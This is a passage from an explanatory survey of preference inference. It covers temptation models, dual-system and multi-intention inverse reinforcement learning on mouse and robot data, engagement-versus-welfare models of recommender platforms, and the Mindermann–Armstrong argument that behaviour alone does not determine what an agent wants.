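This account has one agent with one consistent ranking of menus. The conflict shows up as a preference for a shorter menu, which a person without temptation never has. The functions $u$ and $v$ help represent that ranking, and the analyst need not assign them to separate selves. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, likewise ask what behaviour temptation can explain in a person who is otherwise a standard rational agent. They point out that Gul and Pesendorfer restrict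 the possibilities with an axiom called set betweenness, under which the union of two menus ranks no higher than the better menu and no lower than the worse.

This approach requires data that the record of 100 evenings doesn't contain. A drinker who refuses easily and one who refuses at a cost of 1 make the same choice when offered a drink. They differ earlier, in whether they would give something up to spend the evening somewhere nobody offers one.

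### Inverting two systems from behaviour

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, turned these ideas into an inference method. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. He adds that he uses the language of desires and conflict for intuition and does not mean to imply that little people are fighting inside someone's head.

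His example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's rewards are $r_1 = 1$ for the donut and 0 for the kale. System 2's are $r_2 = -1$ for the donut and 1 for the kale. If $a^*$ is the action that system 1 favours, the dieter chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,\big[r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big]$$

The second term, the control cost, is the reward that system 1 gives up, multiplied by a parameter $\psi$. The donut is worth −1, since taking it needs no control, and the kale is worth $1 - \psi$. The dieter chooses kale if $\psi$ is at most 2 and the donut if $\psi$ is higher. With $\psi = 1$, the numbers are the same as in the drinker's menu.

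Now suppose the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow. Each system discounts tomorrow's reward, system 1 by $\gamma_1$ and system 2 by the larger factor $\gamma_2$. Choosing kale over the donut adds $2\gamma_2$ for system 2 and subtracts $\psi\gamma_1$ for control, so the dieter picks kale whenever $\psi \le 2\gamma_2/\gamma_1$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.99$, the threshold is 3.3. A dieter with $\psi$ between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut now and commits to kale for tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal, but here each system discounts exponentially.

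In a sequence of decisions, the control cost depends on what system 1 expects to happen next. Peysakhovich considers two possibilities. A naive system 1 assumes that its own preferred policy will govern every later step. The agent then behaves like an ordinary rational agent whose reward at each step is

$$r_2(s,a) - \psi\,\big[Q_1^*(s,a_1^*) - Q_1^*(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q_1^*$ is system 1's own forecast of discounted reward and $a_1^*$ is its favoured action in that state. A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts the policy $\pi$ that the agent will follow. The agent then chooses $\pi$ to maximise

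$$V_2(s,\pi) - \psi\,\big[V_1(s,\pi_1^*) - V_1(s,\pi)\big]$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two systems' values for a policy and $\pi_1^*$ is the policy that system 1 would prefer. Since $V_1(s,\pi_1^*)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, this amounts to maximising $V_2 + \psi V_1$. The two values have different discount rates, so no single standard value function can represent them. The algorithm therefore keeps track of both and picks the action with the highest combined value in each state. The words "naive" and "sophisticated" here describe system 1's expectations about the whole agent, whereas for hyperbolic discounters they describe a person's expectations about their own future choices.

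### The donut and kale experiment

Peysakhovich tested the method on simulated agents in a small grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie. Reaching either one ended the episode. The rewards were the dieter's, with $\gamma_1 = 0.6$, $\gamma_2 = 0.99$ and $\psi = 5$. With $\psi = 5$, the dieter in the simpler example would take the donut both today and tomorrow. For a snack two steps away, the threshold rises to 5.4, so the dieter would choose kale.

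Distance also mattered in the grid. An agent starting in the corner walked round the donut to reach the kale, while one starting close to the donut ate it. With a naive system 1, the agent kept well away from the donut, because every step that didn't lead towards it incurred a control cost, which was larger at close range. With a sophisticated system 1, the agent passed one step away from the donut. Peysakhovich thinks the naive version is more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiment.

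He then generated 50 routes for each kind of agent, with very little noise, and fitted three models to them by maximum likelihood. Ordinary IRL assigned a liking for donuts to both kinds of agent, because a single reward function could not otherwise explain why agents who started near the donut ate it. The correctly specified dual-system models recovered the underlying preferences well and assigned a liking for donuts only to system 1.

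One misspecified dual-system model, which assumed a sophisticated system 1 when the agents had a naive one, still ranked the preferences correctly. The reverse misspecification led to the same mistake as ordinary IRL. The analyst therefore needs a roughly correct account of how the two systems interact, in addition to knowing that both are at work.

Because of this mistake, an assistant meant to help could do harm. Suppose that having no snack is worth 0 to both systems. If somebody puts a donut in front of the agent, resisting it has a disutility of 5, so the agent eats it and system 2 ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would have had with no donut in sight. An assistant relying on ordinary IRL would supply the donut and treat the agent's eating it as confirmation that the agent wanted it.

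These tests on simulated data show that the method can recover two reward functions when two systems produced the behaviour, but they don't show that people work this way. Peysakhovich also gave the models the true discount rates, which helps considerably.

For example, at a precision of 1, the drinker's net value of −0.75 for accepting could combine a system 2 value of −2.94 with a system 1 pull of 2.19, or a system 2 value of −1.75 with a pull of 1. Both predict 32 acceptances in 100 evenings. If the person had to order the drink at breakfast, one step ahead, the model with the grid's discount rates would predict an order on 17% of mornings in the first case and 24% in the second. But an analyst who could also adjust $\gamma_1$ could set it to 0.14 in the second case and get 17% there too.

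### Engagement read as preference

Social media companies face this inference problem on a large scale, since they can observe how long people stay but not how much they benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users better off, so any harm comes from its model of the user rather than from a profit motive.

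A user consumes a stream of items. Each gives system 2 an average value of $\bar v$ as long as it is still interested, and costs it $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$. System 1 is attracted by each item with probability $p$, and if so, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when system 1 is not attracted can system 2 decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. System 2 foresees all this when it decides whether to visit at all. If the user visits, system 2's expected net utility $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

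$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the period when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the surplus items the user consumes because system 1 keeps going. If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ is negative, the user stays away. The table uses $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

| $q$ | $p$ | Expected items | Expected net utility |
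|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

As moreishness rises over the first three rows, engagement grows and welfare falls. A platform that measured only engagement would keep increasing moreishness until $p$ passed 0.8, when the user would suddenly quit. The last two rows swap $p$ and $q$, which raises net utility from 1 to 7 but leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, so no amount of data on session length would distinguish the two users.

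More moreish content can raise utility if it is also more valuable. When $\bar v = 3 + p$, for example, utility rises until $p$ reaches about 0.29. Engagement keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.85, where utility has fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content gives the user strictly less utility than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer with less value per item. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second case if one short video would have been enough. The second case requires no inner conflict, so a gap between engagement and welfare doesn't by itself show that the user has two systems. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

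They advise platforms to find out which kind of content they have. User surveys are too scarce to guide every ranking decision, but they can show whether changes that increase engagement also increase satisfaction. Platforms should count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer users suggest high moreishness. They can also insert a suggested break, which gives users who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will tend to stay. But minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, because a platform could reach it by having no visitors.

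The model leaves out habit formation and assumes that items are independent. It is a theory of how engagement could mislead and includes no estimates of $p$ or $q$ for any real platform.

### The inversion problem

The same difficulty affects other algorithms trained on human behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) defines an inversion problem as any task whose goal is a mental state that the data do not directly measure. Its example is a smart pantry that learns what to stock from what its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and has settled on keeping a few small bags, as a compromise between two selves. The pantry predicts well what the owner will eat, but it undoes this compromise by gradually replacing the small bags with large ones.

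Some inversion problems don't involve competing selves. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports learns to reproduce what they reported, including when they were tired. Studies suggest errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. Correcting for this would require data on how long each radiologist had been working, which developers typically don't record.

Recent studies have begun to examine engagement and reflective preference on real feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 participants repeatedly saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both made up of posts from their own Twitter timelines. One feed was in Twitter's engagement order and the other was ranked by a specified value, and participants had to say which was which. Both feeds drew on posts Twitter had already selected for engagement, which helps control for the user's interests.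 But the task tests whether people can recognise a value in a feed, which they might do easily without wanting such a feed or benefiting from it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studies users aged 18 to 24 and attributes the gap to fast, automatic decisions overriding reflective ones. This interpretation assumes that stated preferences come from the reflective system, but people may also say what sounds responsible.

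*Compass* (2026) compares two ways of giving reflective preferences a role. Eight people used a system that prompted them to reflect while browsing YouTube, and seven used one in which they set their preferences by hand. Participants had up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. With 15 participants, recruited through personal contacts and assigned alternately, only a large difference would be convincing. But the design allows reflective preferences to change, whereas system 2 in the formal models has fixed preferences.

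### Where each model takes sides

Calling system 2 the true self adds a value judgement to the facts about behaviour, and several of these models make that judgement explicit. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner. Buying fish in advance is rational only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. They find this judgement implicit in Strotz's work, and build it into their own model by assuming that the person shares it. The planner's utility in their model does at least depend on every doer's satisfaction.

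Fudenberg and Levine's model requires a narrower judgement. The long-run and short-run selves agree on the value of each period's outcomes, so siding with the long-run self only means giving weight to the future. An analyst using Gul and Pesendorfer's model can describe choices without taking sides, but would take sides by treating the commitment ranking alone as the person's welfare. The ranking of menus also counts the effort of resisting temptation, so being offered a drink can make the evening worse even if the person refuses it.

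According to Peysakhovich, an advantage of two-system models is that they make it clear whether an intervention helps, provided that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's utility as the true one in their introduction, but acknowledge that a person might instead be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. In the paper on inversion problems, Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences in a footnote as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

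The judgement can reverse the advice, though it doesn't affect how well any of these models fits behaviour. In the third row of the engagement table, the user consumes three surplus items on average, which lower system 2's utility by three units. If each surplus item also gave an impulsive pleasure worth 1 and that pleasure counted, the user's welfare would be 4, the same as with no moreishness, so the platform's longer sessions would have done no harm.

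## Several reward functions in one record: multiple-intention and switching-reward inverse reinforcement learning

In planner and doer models, two systems shape every act. The members of a coalition can also take turns, as the planner and the craving self did over the 100 evenings. Multi-intention IRL is designed to recover such a coalition from behaviour. It assumes that each action follows the Boltzmann rule under one of $K$ reward functions, called intentions. The actions are not labelled by intention, so the analyst has to infer the rewards and the labels together.

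### Sorting whole demonstrations

The simplest version assumes that one intention lasts for a whole demonstration. Monica Babes and colleagues developed it in *Apprenticeship learning about multiple intentions* (2011). *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) describes their method as clustering combined with IRL. The analyst starts without knowing which demonstrations share an intention or what the rewards are. Ordinary IRL could find the reward for each group if the groups were known, but the analyst could easily group the demonstrations only by knowing which reward best explains each one.

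Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two problems. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of demonstrations that intention $k$ governs, and $\pi_k$ the Boltzmann policy for its reward. The expectation step computes the probability that intention $k$ produced demonstration $m$:

$$w_{mk} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_t \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{j} \rho_j \prod_t \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

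The maximisation step refits each reward function to all the demonstrations, weighting demonstration $m$ by $w_{mk}$, and resets $\rho_k$ to the average of $w_{mk}$ over the demonstrations. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the 100 evenings form 20 weeks of five evenings, and one part of the person governs each week. Eleven weeks contain no acceptances, three contain one, one contains four, and five contain five, for a total of 32. The analyst assumes two intentions, A and B, and guesses that the person accepts a drink with probability 0.4 under A and 0.6 under B. These guesses give an 88% probability that a week with no drinks came from A, and the same probability that a week with five came from B. Refitting with these weights moves the two acceptance rates further apart, so the next round assigns weeks to A or B with more certainty.

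| Round | Acceptance rate under A | Acceptance rate under B | Share of weeks under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0.400 | 0.600 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.723 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.951 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.967 | 70% |

At a precision of 1, the final rates correspond to utility differences of −3.11 and +3.37. A single reward function fitted to the same record would give the earlier figure of −0.75. The starting guesses have to differ, because if both rates started at 0.32, every week would be equally likely under A and B, and EM would never separate them.

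The method worked here because control switched between the parts of the person only at weekends. If cravings came on scattered evenings, most weeks would contain behavior from both parts, and sorting whole weeks would give estimates that mix the two rewards.

The same algebra applies whether the weeks come from one person or from 20. Bighashdel and colleagues motivate their method with demonstrations from several experts who want different things, but the equations don't require the experts to be different people. EM can show that two rewards explain the weeks better than one, but the analyst must already know whether those rewards belong to two people or to one person in two moods.

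### Letting the number of intentions grow

Babes and her colleagues' method needs the number of intentions in advance. Fit to the record can't determine this number, because adding an intention never makes the best achievable fit worse. A nonparametric method instead uses a prior that allows any number of intentions but penalizes new ones.

Bighashdel and colleagues use the Chinese restaurant process, a way of writing the Dirichlet process prior that earlier nonparametric work on IRL had used. It takes its name from an image of diners who tend to join tables that are already popular. Suppose the analyst has sorted all $M$ demonstrations except one. Before looking at what happens in the remaining demonstration, the probability that it belongs to an existing intention $k$, or to a new one, is

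$$P(k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

where $M_k$ counts the other demonstrations assigned to $k$. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily new intentions appear. The analyst then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the actions, just as in EM.

For example, suppose EM has sorted 20 weeks into 14 planner weeks and 6 craving weeks, with acceptance rates of 0.05 and 0.95. In a 21st week, the person accepts a drink three times out of five, which is unlikely under either rate. If a new intention starts out indifferent between drinking and refusing, the week belongs to it with probability 68% when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 0.1$, that probability falls to 18%, and the week probably belongs to the craving self instead.

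A full calculation would have to track every possible way of sorting the demonstrations by intention, and the number of ways grows very quickly with the number of demonstrations. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore assign each demonstration to one intention at random, in proportion to the probability of that assignment, and delete any intention left with no demonstrations. Their reward functions are neural networks that share most of their layers, so what the method learns about the surroundings under one intention also helps with the others.

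The experiments used simulated grid worlds with between one and six true reward functions. Versions that fixed the number at two or five imitated the experts worse when that number was too high or too low, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. The best results came with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. Higher values of $\alpha$ produced more intentions, so the analyst who chooses it still influences the count, though less directly than by fixing it.

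### Switching within an episode

Few records are marked where the goal changes. For example, a thirsty mouse may look for water, drink, and then head home without a break. Several methods are designed to find these changes, and they differ mainly in which causes of change they allow.

Dynamic IRL has no sudden switches. Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow proposed it in 2022, suggesting that an animal's goals shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. The reward at time $t$ is a weighted sum of a few maps of the surroundings:

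$$r_t(s) = \sum_k u_k(t)\, g_k(s)$$

Each map $g_k$ shows how attractive every location is for one goal. The weights $u_k(t)$ follow a random walk, so they drift without a trigger. A mouse can be mostly thirsty and slightly curious at once, so the model resembles two systems acting together more than parts taking turns. The analyst estimates the maps, along with each map's weight at every time step.

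*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaces the drift with jumps between intentions. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, models intentions as a Markov chain, so at each step the agent keeps its current intention or switches to another with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The analyst estimates the reward functions, the probabilities of the initial intention, and a table $\Lambda$ whose entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from intention $i$ to intention $j$.

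The chain uses the order of events, which the simple drinker models ignored. Suppose the planner stays in charge from one evening to the next with probability 0.85, and the craving self with probability 0.65. In the long run, the planner is still in charge on 70% of evenings, and the person still accepts 32% of offers. But the person accepts 59% of the time on the evening after a drink, and only 19% on the evening after a refusal.

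EM still applies, but the expectation step has to consider neighbouring moments together, since a craving tonight makes one tomorrow more likely. The standard Baum–Welch algorithm does this with one pass forwards through the record and one backwards. The reward step uses the Boltzmann rule in its logarithmic form, with a precision of 1:

$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \pi(b \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

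Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next leaves the difference in immediate reward. This gives a set of linear equations that the method can solve directly for the reward, instead of searching for it.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated 5 × 5 grid. The agent first heads for a goal, but has a 30% chance of switching policy each time it hits a barrier, for instance by giving up and returning to the start. The Markov model recovered the timing of these switches closely. Dynamic IRL overestimated the probability of giving up early in the episode and underestimated it later, and loosening its random walk made little difference. However, the method from Zhu's group also predicted better when both methods used a single reward function, so part of its advantage did not come from modelling switches. With a well-chosen setting, dynamic IRL also recovered the goal-seeking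 policy more accurately, though it recovered the giving-up policy less well.

A Markov chain cannot represent a switch that depends on where the agent is. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add this dependence in a model called SWIRL. The probability of the next intention depends on the current intention and location, so a mouse can become more likely to stop seeking water when it is at the water port. The rewards also depend on the last $L$ locations, so arriving at the port can be worth more than staying there. The model does this by treating each sequence of recent locations as a single state. With 127 locations and $L=2$, there are 16,129 combinations, but most can't occur because a mouse moves only between neighbouring locations.

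Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, remove the need to choose a length of history. Their model, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which reads the record one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. At step $i$, the network produces a weight $f_k(i)$ for each intention. The model then combines that weight with how well the intention explains the action:

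$$P(z_i = k) = \frac{f_k(i)\,\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_j(i)\,\pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the intention at step $i$. Given the network's weights, the model can handle every step separately, with no backward pass. A switch can depend on anything the summary retains, such as how many times the agent has failed.

| Model | What can trigger a switch | What the analyst estimates | Main computing cost |
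|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Nothing specific; the weights drift with time | Goal maps and their weights at each step | Solving a decision problem for every time step |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Chance, given the current intention | Rewards, initial probabilities and a switching table | Sorting time grows with $nK^2$ for $n$ steps |
| SWIRL | Chance, given the current intention and location | Rewards over recent locations, and switching probabilities for each location | Forward and backward passes, and a number of states that grows quickly with $L$ |
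| PRISM | Whatever the network has learned to remember | Rewards and about 50,000 network parameters | Sorting time grows with $nK$ |

The last column matters less in practice than it might seem. Sheng and colleagues report that each round of fitting on the mouse data took 1.92 seconds. Sorting took 0.03 seconds of that, and recovering the rewards took most of the rest. The whole fit finished in about five minutes on a laptop graphics card.

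### Ten mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have tried all four methods on data from an experiment by Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues, published in 2021. Ten mice with restricted access to water moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, which branched repeatedly from an entrance connected to the home cage. One end node had a water port that dispensed a drink at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by staying.

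Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each and fitted SWIRL to 80% of them. With three intentions, the model produced one reward map that peaked at the water port, one that peaked at the entrance, and one that favoured the rest of the labyrinth, which the researchers named water, home and explore. The researchers did not give the model the location of the port or the entrance, yet visits to the port tended to come at the end of a water segment and visits to the entrance at the end of a home segment. Simpler versions of the model, without the dependence on location and history, switched rapidly between intentions and produced water segments in which the mouse never reached the port.

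The intentions aren't cleanly separated by goal, since the explore map still assigns a good deal of value to water. On a scale from 0 to 1, it assigns 0.7 to arriving at the water port, 0.4 to staying there and 1.0 to leaving it.

PRISM recovered the same three modes from the same 238 trajectories. Sheng and colleagues compared the models by held-out log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model assigns to behaviour it wasn't fitted to. PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL −0.73. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, PRISM typically gave the mice's actual moves a probability of 52%, and SWIRL 48%. PRISM with one intention scored −0.87, or 42%, and guessing at random among four actions would give 25%. Allowing several rewards therefore improved the predictions more than switching from SWIRL to PRISM did.

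That last comparison may also make PRISM look better than it is. In the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. If Sheng and colleagues used the resulting weights to score held-out behaviour, the model could have chosen the intention that best explained an action it had already been given. The drinker example shows how large this effect can be. If cravings strike at random, a forecast made without knowing each evening's choice scores about −0.63. A network that has been given the choice can attribute every acceptance to the craving self and every refusal to the planner. Each choice then has a probability of 0.95, and the score rises to −0.05 without the network predicting anything.

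In another study of the labyrinth, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) question whether behaviour divides into separate modes. They build every policy from a shared set of motifs, which are patterns of movement learned from how actions change the animal's situation. Several motifs can be active at once. For freely moving mice, the motif weights changed smoothly, and the model distinguished real from mismatched movements better than three other methods, including a widely used one that assigns a single label to each moment.

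This is weaker evidence against switching in the labyrinth, because Wang and colleagues first used an existing segmentation method to divide those records into water seeking, home seeking and exploration. They then fitted separate weights to each group. Most motifs served mainly one of the three modes, which they interpret as competition between motivations. Whether behaviour changes gradually or abruptly may also depend on the timescale, since a mouse can pass gradually from walking to sniffing and still change its destination abruptly.

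### Frustration and robot arms

Researchers can't check inferred goals against a mouse's real ones, so Sheng and colleagues also used a simulation in which they knew the agent's goals. The agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid towards the far corner but may give up and go back to the start. A hidden counter $c$ rises by one each time the agent meets a barrier, and the probability of giving up is the smaller of $0.15c$ and 0.9. This probability is 15% after one barrier and 60% after four. The counter returns to zero when the agent gives up.

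No Markov chain over two intentions can represent this exactly, because the chance of giving up depends on the number of setbacks since the last switch. PRISM fit the held-out data best, and its estimate of the current intention followed the hidden counter, changing sharply after repeated barriers. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning fit nearly as well.

The results for the rewards themselves are more mixed. In Sheng and colleagues' table, PRISM has a smaller error than a single-reward model on the abandon intention (5.60 against 6.74) but a larger one on the goal intention (2.40 against 2.06). This contradicts their statement that PRISM had the smallest error under both intentions. The single reward seems to have captured the agent's usual aim and missed the other one, much as a single reward for the drinker would mostly describe the planner if cravings were rare.

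They also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 visual states and the movements into 32 actions, then fitted four intentions without using labels for what the recordings showed. The resulting segments corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments, which they call idle. These phases appeared consistently across different objects and settings.

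Someone who reaches for a cup, grips it and carries it to a shelf may want only one thing throughout, the cup on the shelf, so it would be odd to say that the operator's wants changed four times. The algorithm needs several reward functions because its states are clusters of images, and the reward for closing the gripper depends on what the person has done so far and what remains to be done. "Intention" is a technical term here that can refer to a stage of a plan.

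### How the studies chose the number of intentions

Different choices of $K$ have produced different accounts of the same mice. Zhu and colleagues chose $K$ using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model by its fit, minus a penalty for each extra parameter. On 200 trajectories from the water-restricted mice, a model with two intentions scored best, and they named these intentions thirsty and tired. The thirsty policy led directly to the port, and the tired policy led back to the entrance. Exploration appeared as a separate intention only in a second group of mice, which had unrestricted access to water.

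Ke and colleagues tried two to five intentions on their longer trajectories and chose three as the best fit. Sheng and colleagues also used three, partly for practical reasons. The labyrinth has two obvious events, drinking and going home, exploration accounts for the rest, and using three made their results comparable with SWIRL's. They add that the fit levels off from four intentions, but their held-out score keeps rising by smaller amounts, from −0.65 with three intentions to −0.59 with four, −0.55 with five and −0.52 with six. On the robot data the score was still rising steeply at six, but they chose four because with more than four the segments became too short to name.

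Interpretability also decided the matter in another experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Nine mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the rewarded side changed whenever a mouse had learned it. The information criterion found both two and three intentions reasonable, and the researchers picked three because the result made more biological sense:

- *exploitation*, in which the mouse returned to a spout that had just paid and left one that had not, and was correct 86% of the time;
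- *disengagement*, in which it chose more or less at random after an error, and was correct 64% of the time;
- *exploration*, in which it switched sides whatever had happened, and was correct 56% of the time.

A mouse probably wants water in all three cases, and only its strategy or level of attention changes. IRL will still fit a reward function to a disengaged mouse, because it can explain choices only by what the animal values. In the same way, it could infer an extra "self" for a drinker who sometimes accepts a drink out of inattention.

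Researchers can still have good reasons for their choice of $K$. Zhu and colleagues argue that setting it by hand lets researchers decide how detailed a description they need, and two or six intentions may each be useful for some purpose. But the number depends on the penalty, the length of the trajectories and the researcher's wish for clear labels, so it is poor evidence of how many wants an animal has.

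It is even poorer evidence about the number of agents. The labyrinth data came from ten mice, and the models used one shared set of three rewards for all of them. Lasting differences between mice, like those between drivers in the Google Maps study, could therefore appear only as noise or as differences in how often each intention occurred.

Evidence other than behaviour could help show whether the modes correspond to anything in the animal. Ke and colleagues had such evidence for a different set of recordings, which tracked mice wandering around an empty arena and measured dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in part of the brain. They fitted five modes and compared each mode's reward map with the dopamine levels during that mode. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.48 for two modes and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three. These results partially support some of the recovered rewards,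 but they are not evidence that each reward belongs to a separate subagent.

### One agent whose reward depends on its history

Wang and colleagues write that a single reward function cannot adequately capture the mice's competing motivations. That is true if the reward depends only on location, because a thirsty mouse and a sated mouse turn in different directions at the same junction, and fixed values for each place cannot explain both turns. But a single reward function that also depends on thirst can explain both turns as the choices of one mouse with stable preferences.

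A reward machine is a precise way to write such a function. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, define it as a small set of memory states with two rules. When something relevant happens, one rule gives the next memory state and the other gives the reward. The reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the current state of the environment.

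A machine for the labyrinth might have two memory states, thirsty and sated. Reaching the port when thirsty gives a reward of 1 and changes the memory to sated. Reaching home when sated gives a reward of 1 and changes it back to thirsty. If the analyst redefines the state as the pair (location, memory), 127 locations become 254 states. The reward then depends only on the current state again, and ordinary IRL applies.

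Ke and colleagues used nearly this process to generate artificial data for testing SWIRL. Their simulated agent had a water reward and a home reward, and it tended to switch to the home reward after visiting the port and to the water reward after returning home. They described it as one agent alternating between two reward maps, but it could equally be described as one agent with one reward and a memory.

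The analyst can't observe the machine's memory, so Topper and colleagues infer it from behaviour alone. They propose a machine at random, compute how probable it makes the recorded actions, change some of its rules, and usually keep the change if the probability improves. Early on, the search also accepts many changes that lower the probability, so that it doesn't get stuck, but it accepts fewer of them as it proceeds.

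In one of the three grid worlds, an agent fetches coffee and delivers it to an office. A method for inferring several intentions might identify a desire for the coffee machine followed by a desire for the office, whereas a reward machine represents a single desire to deliver coffee and tracks whether the agent is carrying any. In another grid world, a wet agent must dry itself with a towel before it can recharge.

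Agents trained on the inferred machines earned as much as the demonstrators in one of these worlds and more in the other two. In a version of the coffee task with a weak and a strong machine, their average reward was 2.0, compared with the demonstrator's 1.37. They could earn more because they didn't have to copy the demonstrators' random errors. These were small problems, however, and the algorithm was given the relevant events, the possible reward values and the number of memory states. Choosing the number of memory states is the same decision as choosing $K$, so the single-agent account still requires that choice.

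The two accounts make different predictions about planning. In the models of Zhu, Ke, Sheng and their colleagues, the policy for each intention maximises that intention's reward as if the intention would never change. An agent with a reward machine takes into account that its reward will change and can prepare for the change.

Suppose a thirsty mouse is two steps from each of two water ports. Home is one step from the first port and four from the second. Under an intention that rewards only water, the two ports have equal value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mouse that expects to want home after drinking values the first route at $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 = 1.54$ and the second at $0.9^2 + 0.9^6 = 1.34$. At a precision of 10, it takes the first route 88% of the time. That result would favour a single planner that looks ahead. An even split would be harder to interpret, since it could come from separate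 drives or from one mouse that doesn't think past its next drink.

When the agent does no planning, the difference can be almost undetectable. In the Markov version of the drinker example, the person accepted 59% of offers after a drink and 19% after a refusal. One person with a mild habit could produce the same two figures. At a precision of 1, this person would value accepting at +0.35 relative to refusing if they drank the evening before, and at −1.42 if they didn't. The two models' predictions differ only over longer sequences. After two acceptances in a row, the switching model predicts another with probability 62%, while the habit model still predicts 59%. A record of 100 evenings would contain about 18 chances to observe this, far too few to detect a gap of three percentage points.

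### Human self-control

None of these studies applies its method to human self-control. Their real data come from mice, macaques drawing shapes in one of Wang's experiments, and people operating robot arms. The closest work on people is Kim and colleagues' model of varying foresight, which has only one reward function.

Applying the existing methods to the drinker would raise a problem that doesn't arise with the mice, because a planner who expects to stay in charge has no reason to join a Christmas club, or to avoid a doughnut shop as Beth did in Evans and colleagues' example. The model would have to treat such precautions as noise or add another intention to explain them. A useful version for people would therefore have to make planning under each intention account for when the others are likely to take over.

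It would also need more data than a diary of offers and refusals. The labyrinth models learned from 119,000 steps across 127 locations, and the mouse's position was a strong clue to what it was looking for. The drinker's record has 100 entries and only two possible actions. Adding the time of day, the company, the last drink and the money left for the month would make it easier to tell when the person's behaviour changes, and would also give a single reward function more circumstances to depend on.

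## Why behaviour alone cannot fix the unit

A longer, more detailed record would help an analyst predict what the drinker will do, and a complete one would show what they do in every possible situation. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record does not determine what the person wants.

### One policy, many planners

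Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Naive hyperbolic discounting is an example of a planner. The methods in earlier sections fixed the planner in advance or chose it from a small family. Mindermann and Armstrong consider the case where the analyst knows nothing about the planner.

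"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$ meets the requirement. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

For example, suppose the drinker accepted on 32 evenings, all after bad days at work, and refused on the other 68. At least five pairs fit this record perfectly.

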